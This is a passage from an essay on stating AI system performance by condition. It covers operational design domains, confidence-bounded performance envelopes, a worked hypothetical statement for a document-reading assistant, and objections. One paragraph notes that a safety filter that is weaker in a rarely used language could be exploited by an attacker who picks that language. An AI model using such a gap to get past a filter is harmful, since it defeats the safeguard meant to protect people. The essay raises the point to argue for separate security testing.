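These figures probably overstate how much developers withhold. The system reads from a community database and automatically generated summaries of benchmarks, so a setting that a developer put in a technical appendix could count as missing if nobody had entered it. The completeness figure also depends on how many fields the researchers chose to include. The disagreement between organisations is harder to dismiss, although people may be more likely to repeat a test whose result they already doubt. If two testers get different scores and neither publishes its settings, readers can't tell whether one made a mistake or they tested under different conditions.

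Even a report that breaks its results down well is less useful if it omits the test settings. A developer might publish accuracy for ten languages without stating how much the model could reason before answering, how many attempts it had or which tools it could use. Customers could then compare the languages, but wouldn't know whether to expect the same accuracy from the version they buy.

### Forecast errors by lead time

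Weather agencies have reported errors by condition for decades. The US National Hurricane Center publishes the average error of its track forecasts for each lead time, from 12 hours to five days ahead. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a town that a storm may reach in three days can look up the typical error at 72 hours. An average over all lead times would overstate the error of tomorrow's forecast and understate it for one five days ahead.

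METR's results by task length use the same idea. Hurricane forecasters soon learn where the storm actually went, so the center can check its forecasts over a whole season of real use. Few AI developers have that advantage. The developer of the document-reading assistant usually doesn't find out whether it read a customer's page correctly unless someone checks by hand.

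## What should a statement of performance by condition contain?

Existing rules call for developers to name the circumstances that affect accuracy, but mostly let them choose the format. Makers of automated vehicles have a more developed practice, because a car that drives itself well on a dry motorway may be dangerous on an icy street.

### Operational design domains

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. The standard definition, which Wiesbrock (2026) quotes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, covers restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Manufacturers can describe a domain in the common format set by the international standard ISO 34503. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026)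 explains that ISO 34503 covers vehicles that drive themselves only under some conditions. A vehicle that could drive itself under any conditions would not need such a description, because its domain would have no limits.

Railway engineers have adopted the idea too. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 German rail specification and gives a simple example from industry. Experts set limits for a system that looks for welding defects in photographs: an acceptable range of brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of up to 5 millimetres.

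Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the European Union's aviation safety agency applies the concept to any AI-based system. They point out that experts usually write the domain early in development and often leave it incomplete. The range for one quantity, such as altitude, may be obvious, but relationships between quantities, such as how a safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility, are much harder to write down.

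Their alternative is to derive the domain from recorded conditions. Each record i gives any new condition x a score α_i(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as x becomes less similar to the record. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

where Π means multiplying over all the records. If two records give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a set threshold. Christensen and colleagues tried the method on synthetic problems and a real aviation case. It can capture relationships that experts would miss, but records of where a system has operated don't show how well it performed there.

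### From a design domain to a performance envelope

Engineers use "operational design domain" loosely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that it can mean anything from the conditions they ideally expect to the ones they can specify. In either sense, it describes the conditions a system is intended for, whereas a performance envelope is the set of conditions within which the system has been shown to meet a stated level of performance. The developer of the document-reading assistant might design it for every kind of English-language page, test it on clean scans, poor scans and handwriting, and find that it meets the target only on clean scans. Its performance envelope would then include only clean scans.

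To construct an envelope, a tester needs a minimum level T and a confidence interval for each condition. If L_h is the lower limit of the interval for condition h, the envelope is

E(T) = {h : L_h ≥ T}

that is, every condition whose lower limit is at least T. Using the lower limit instead of the estimate keeps out conditions that may have passed by luck. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the same rule to failures: as in the law firm's test of its memos, the upper confidence bound has to be below the buyer's limit.

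When there are many conditions, a few may still be listed as meeting the minimum by luck. With two-sided 95% intervals, a condition whose true performance is just below the minimum has about a one-in-forty chance of being listed.

### Proposals for general AI systems

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that nobody has yet specified operating conditions for AI agents the way safety standards require for aircraft software. Several proposals would fill part of this gap.

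*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives five headings for describing the domain of a multi-purpose model: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface), protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at risk. An assessor goes through combinations of these and asks what could go wrong. One sample entry combines human health, end users, training data and race, and describes a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin. The sample entries illustrate the method but do not test it. The headings are better suited to finding hazards than to reporting accuracy, because they omit input quality and task length.

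Wiesbrock adds how often each condition occurs, by dividing the domain into classes and giving each one a probability. If three-sevenths of a country's cats and dogs are dogs, and a third of the dogs are black, black dogs get a probability of one-seventh. A complex domain has too many combinations for anyone to write out the probability of each, so the modeller specifies how common each feature is and how features depend on each other, such as that lightning is more likely in a storm, and an algorithm calculates the rest. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation.

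He also shows why a target should apply to each group separately. Suppose a train is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track, but it misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly one in 100 million, yet the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows.

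*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) requires evaluators to declare an "operational envelope" before testing, which is a set of criteria for acceptable behaviour in a stated setting. It describes what the system should do, whereas a performance envelope describes what tests have shown. The paper's hypothetical example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. One criterion is that the chatbot must ask about a user's vaccination status if it is unknown. Experts weight each criterion by the harm that failing to meet it could cause.

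The report then gives two results, coverage and performance, which evaluators must never merge. Coverage is the weighted share of declared criteria that they tested, and performance is how the system did on the tested criteria. The chatbot has a coverage of 62%, and it passes 71% of the tested criteria, fails 22% and gets no clear verdict on 7%. If the criteria had equal weights, it would have passed only 44% of all declared criteria (0.62 × 0.71). Separating the two results is a good safeguard against selective testing. But a criterion can count as covered after a single test question, even if the verdict was "cannot be determined", so readers also need the number of cases behind each verdict.

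The most detailed format is the Agent Reliability Profile, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). A profile describes an agent as one institution has set it up, including how independently the agent acts, where it works, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. The profile is "asserted" if it relies on the institution's own documents without any testing, "validated" if the institution has tested the agent, and "verified" if an independent assessor has tested it.

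One sample profile covers an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts at a retail bank. The agent may read case data, draft a report and recommend a decision, but may not close a case or contact a customer. The profile's claim doesn't cover sanctions evasion or other countries, and it lapses after a month or any material change. One condition for issuing the profile is that the agent fabricates no facts, but the example doesn't specify how many runs the bank must check. If 100 independent runs contained no fabrication, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried the format on real deployments.

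### A worked statement

The developer of the document-reading assistant could combine these ideas with the sampling and weighting rules from remote sensing. In the hypothetical statement below, a page counts as correct only if the assistant gets every name, date and amount right.

| Condition | Share of use | Pages right | Accuracy (95% interval) | Verdicts overturned in audit | In envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
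| Clean scans | 70% | 190 of 200 | 95% (91% to 97%) | 1 of 100 | Yes |
| Poor scans | 20% | 160 of 200 | 80% (74% to 85%) | 2 of 100 | Not shown |
| Handwriting | 10% | 100 of 200 | 50% (43% to 57%) | 6 of 100 | No |
| All, weighted by use | 100% | | 87.5% (85% to 90%) | | |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 with standard settings |
| Target population | Scanned pages in English that customers sent in October 2026, except the 8% from customers who don't allow review |
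| Sample | 200 pages drawn at random from each condition |
| Minimum level | 75% in each condition, judged by the lower limit of the interval |
| Grading | Two people read each page without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third settled disagreements. Auditors regraded 100 pages per condition |
| Untested | Other languages, phone photographs, handwriting from before 1950 |
| Outside the envelope | The assistant sorts pages first and sends poor scans and handwriting to a person. In the test, the sorting step let through 30 of 200 poor scans and 12 of 200 handwritten pages, and held back 10 of 200 clean scans |
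| Valid until | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the model, settings or sorting step changes, or handwriting exceeds 15% of use |

The accuracies come from a test with the sorting step turned off, so they cover every page in the sample.

Accuracy on poor scans is above the minimum, but its lower limit is 74%, so poor scans stay outside the envelope. If the developer tested 300 poor scans and the system again got 80% right, the lower limit would rise to just over 75% and poor scans would qualify. With a minimum of 90%, the envelope would still contain clean scans, but at 95% it would be empty.

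Grading errors could change the result for poor scans in either direction, but not the results for clean scans or handwriting. For clean scans, the audit is consistent with up to 5% of verdicts being wrong. Even if all of those errors favoured the assistant, the lower limit would be about 86%, still above the minimum. For handwriting, up to 12% of verdicts could be wrong. Even if all of those errors counted against the assistant, the upper limit would be about 69%, which is below the minimum.

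The entry on behaviour outside the envelope follows a common principle in safety engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests claiming that a system is safe only within a validated envelope, and that it halts, does less or hands over to a person when it leaves that envelope. This claim depends on the system detecting that it has left, so the statement also reports the sorting step's errors.

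### A buyer with mostly handwritten pages

Suppose a records office's documents are 80% handwriting, 15% poor scans and 5% clean scans. Weighted by those shares, the assistant's expected accuracy is 0.80 × 50% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 95%, or about 57%, with a margin of about ±6 points. That is far below the overall figure of 87.5% and the minimum of 75%.

The office might hope the sorting step would protect it by sending difficult pages to staff. The table shows what happens to 10,000 pages, assuming the pages the sorting step misses are as hard to read as others of their type.

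| Pages the assistant reads without a person | Developer's mix | Records office |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 6,650 | 475 |
| Poor scans | 300 | 225 |
| Handwriting | 60 | 480 |
| Total | 7,010 | 1,180 |
| Read correctly | 94% | 74% |

The sorting step makes errors at the same rates in both places, but clean scans are rare in the office, so most of the pages it lets through there are not clean. In remote sensing terms, the clean-scan class has low user's accuracy. The office should therefore not let the assistant work unsupervised.

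The office could still use the assistant to produce drafts, which would require a different minimum accuracy. Suppose staff need m minutes to type a page from scratch and c minutes to check a draft, and retype every page that is wrong. With accuracy a, the average time per page is c + (1 − a)m, which is less than m whenever a is greater than c/m. If typing takes three minutes and checking takes one, drafts save time at any accuracy above 33%. The lower limit for handwriting is 43%, so the office can expect to save a little time. At 50% accuracy, 100 handwritten pages would take 250 minutes instead of 300.

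This works only if staff really check the drafts. If they missed one error in ten, about 5% of the handwritten pages would go into the records with mistakes. Hsu and colleagues warn that people who approve an agent's work can start accepting everything, and suggest planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. The office would also need to test a random sample of its own ledgers from before 1950, since the statement doesn't cover them.

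### Objections to publishing envelopes

A general-purpose model has far more uses than anyone could list. Khlaaf replies that AI assessors should take each intended use separately, just as aviation authorities approve a particular design under specific requirements rather than certifying aircraft in general. The developer can list any use it hasn't tested as "untested". This works well for a product with a few known uses, but a general chatbot would have a long list of untested ones. Its developer could start by testing the most common uses, since three broad categories made up nearly 80% of conversations in the study of ChatGPT's consumer use.

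Agents are harder to cover in such a statement because they choose their own sources and tools as they work. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these could not support broad claims about how such systems behave. They think narrower claims about a bounded mission are achievable if testing methods mature. For platforms on which staff continually build new agents, Hsu and colleagues propose certifying only what no agent on the platform can do. This limits the damage an agent could cause but doesn't establish the quality of its work.

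Declared limits could also shift blame to users. A developer might declare a narrow envelope, sell the system for every use and treat any failure outside the envelope as misuse. Khlaaf notes that companies have already used a "human in the loop" to shift accountability. Publishing usage shares makes it harder to shift blame this way. In the statement above, 30% of the developer's traffic falls outside the envelope, so the developer can hardly call handwriting an unexpected use. A developer who can detect handwritten pages also has little excuse for processing them without a warning. Contracts and courts would still have to decide who pays for an error.

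A detailed list of weaknesses may help attackers, which is a serious concern for security systems. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests in English but only 70% in a language that accounts for 1% of requests. Its average is 98.7%, but an attacker who knew about the gap would use that language and succeed 30% of the time. Zhao accepts that average failure rates don't cover people who choose their inputs to defeat a system, and says security needs its own tests and claim. Until the developer fixes such a gap, it seems reasonable to give the details only to customers and regulators. There is much less reason to keep the assistant's weakness on handwriting secret, since anyone could discover it by testing a few pages. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question which details can stay private without preventing outsiders from verifying a result.

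The last objection is that developers release new versions faster than anyone can test them. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests, with a full test after any material change. Hsu and colleagues propose publishing a list of changes that cancel a profile or require a partial retest, but they don't yet know which changes need only a partial retest. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that revising the domain after retraining a model is slow and expensive.

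Retesting the document-reading assistant would take fairly little work, because the 600 pages already have reference answers. Using the same pages also makes changes easier to detect. Suppose an update lowers the number of clean scans read correctly from 190 to 180. If the two versions had read different samples of 200 pages, the drop of 5 percentage points would have a margin of error of ±5.1 points and could be due to chance. Suppose instead that both versions read the same 200 pages, and the new one got 12 wrong that the old one got right and 2 right that the old one got wrong. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. The developer should keep these pages out of training and replace some of them for each test. Otherwise, the assistant may improve on the test pages without improving on customers' pages.

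An agent with memory can change even without an update, because what it stores from one task affects how it handles the next. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the decision to use such a system as one its operators must keep renewing. They recommend setting conditions under which the evidence expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.
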